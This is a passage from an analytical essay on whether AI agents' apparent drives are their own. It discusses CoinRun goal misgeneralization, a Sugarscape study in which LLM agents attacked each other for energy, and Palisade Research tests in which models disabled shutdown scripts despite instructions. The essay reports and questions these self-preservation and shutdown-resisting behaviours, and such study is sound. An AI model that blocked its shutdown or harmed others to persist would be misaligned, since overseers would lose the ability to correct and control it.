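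Humans are the usual comparison. Natural selection favored people who had more offspring, but it left them wanting other things, such as sex, company and sweet food, and few men try to father as many children as possible through sperm banks. The human taste for sugar is especially like the agent's taste for keys, because each developed where its object was scarce and persists where there is more of it than is useful.

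A goal does not become an agent's own just because its designers never wanted it. Suppose a second team had wanted an agent to run to the end of each level and had used the coin only to mark the spot. With the same levels, rewards and random numbers, that team would have produced exactly the same agent, and its goal would have been the one they wanted.

On Garson's theory, though, there is a reason to call the agent's behaviour a mistake regardless of what its designers intended. Training reinforced running right because it ended in touching the coin, and reaching the end without the coin earned nothing. Getting the coin is therefore the function of running right, and the agent fails at this when it runs past the coin. Contraception similarly prevents sex from performing one of its functions. Garson accepts that functions can conflict. He suggests that natural selection gave the brain's reward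 system the function of promoting things like eating, while in an addict, drug-taking acquires the function of releasing dopamine. Neither function determines what is good for the addict.

A couple using contraception gain something by it, whatever selection favoured, but the CoinRun agent is no better or worse off wherever it ends up in the level. When it runs past the coin, it misses a reward that matters only during training.

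### Agents that attack for energy

Language-model agents provide a more striking example of drives that nobody seems to have installed. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put such agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation. At each step, a program sent every agent a description of its surroundings and its remaining energy, and the language model generated written reasoning and chose an action. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions did not tell the agents to survive or to do anything else in particular.

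Agents looked for food anyway. In a version with plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced although nobody had asked them to, and used 150 units each time. Most reproduced soon after they had enough units, while some saved up more first.

In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Each agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. They repeated the test with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure to the north, but the only route crossed poison that would soon kill it.

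| Model | Attacked | Attacked after the "game" sentence | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

Without poison in the way, all six models went for the treasure every time. Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They reason that GPT-4o was not merely playing a game when it attacked, because it attacked less when it took the situation for a game.

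Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, so each probably comes from only about six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

The results of the two experiments are also hard to explain by a single survival drive, which should have made the models that killed to stay alive avoid the poison too. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, but it usually refused to cross the poison. Refusing may not even be a sign of self-preservation, since an agent that reads "you will die soon" might conclude that it could not bring back the treasure, or that the warning was meant to stop it.

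Experiments on shutdown have been similarly ambiguous. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, even when their instructions told them to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it stopped interfering once the instructions said clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems, so it had apparently been trying to finish its work. Palisade also found that models' behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested a story of self-preservation.

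### Imitation as a third origin

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their agents' behaviour to the text the models learned from. People often write about danger, hunger and competition, and evolution helped shape how they think about these things. A model that learns to predict such writing may pick up the same patterns. This can happen without an engineer telling the model to value its energy, and without selection among earlier models for surviving longer by doing so.

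Some details support this explanation. The instructions already contained the elements of a survival story, with agents that "die" and the option to "attack and kill" each other, though attacks were about as common in preliminary tests that left out the word "kill". One agent wrote in its notes about maintaining "colony viability", in the style of a nature documentary, although there was no colony in the instructions. If a model continues whatever story it seems to be in, a single sentence about a game could easily change what it does next, whereas a food-deprived rat stays hungry however its cage is described.

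These agents' training on human text connects them to natural selection, but does not give them the kind of function that hunger has in rats. Natural selection favoured hunger in rats because it kept them alive, whereas training favoured a model's sentence about needing energy because people write such sentences. On Garson's theory, the sentence's function is to match human writing, not to save an agent.

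Reinforcement learning might still produce self-preservation without imitation of human text. If engineers reward a model only for finished tasks, any interruption reduces its reward, so training could favour avoiding interruptions. The models in these experiments had learned from both human text and reinforcement, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which was responsible. Researchers could compare a model before and after its reinforcement learning. If the earlier version, given the same story, was just as likely to attack or to block a shutdown, the imitation explanation would be stronger.

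A drive can be an animal's own even if it was copied from others. In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues showed that laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of them after watching other monkeys react fearfully to snakes. The fear is now part of the observing monkey, responds to real snakes, and may save her from a bite.

The evidence does not yet show that a language-model agent has even the first part of this, a state that regulates its behaviour as hunger does. Floreano and Mondada tested for such a state in the Khepera by varying its starting charge, but Masumori and Ikegami started both agents with 20 units of energy in every trial of their harshest test. They could start agents with 20, 100 or 300 units and see whether attacks become steadily more common as energy falls. They could also call the energy "points" and replace death with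 leaving the grid. If the pattern survived those changes, it would be much harder to explain as a response to words like "energy" and "death".

Even then, the agent would lack the monkey's stake in the result. When an agent in the simulation dies, the program stops prompting the model to write that agent's part, and the model's weights don't change. In the trials with two agents, the same model seems to have written both parts. If so, GPT-4o had been writing the victim's part as well as the attacker's when one agent killed its neighbour for 20 units of energy.
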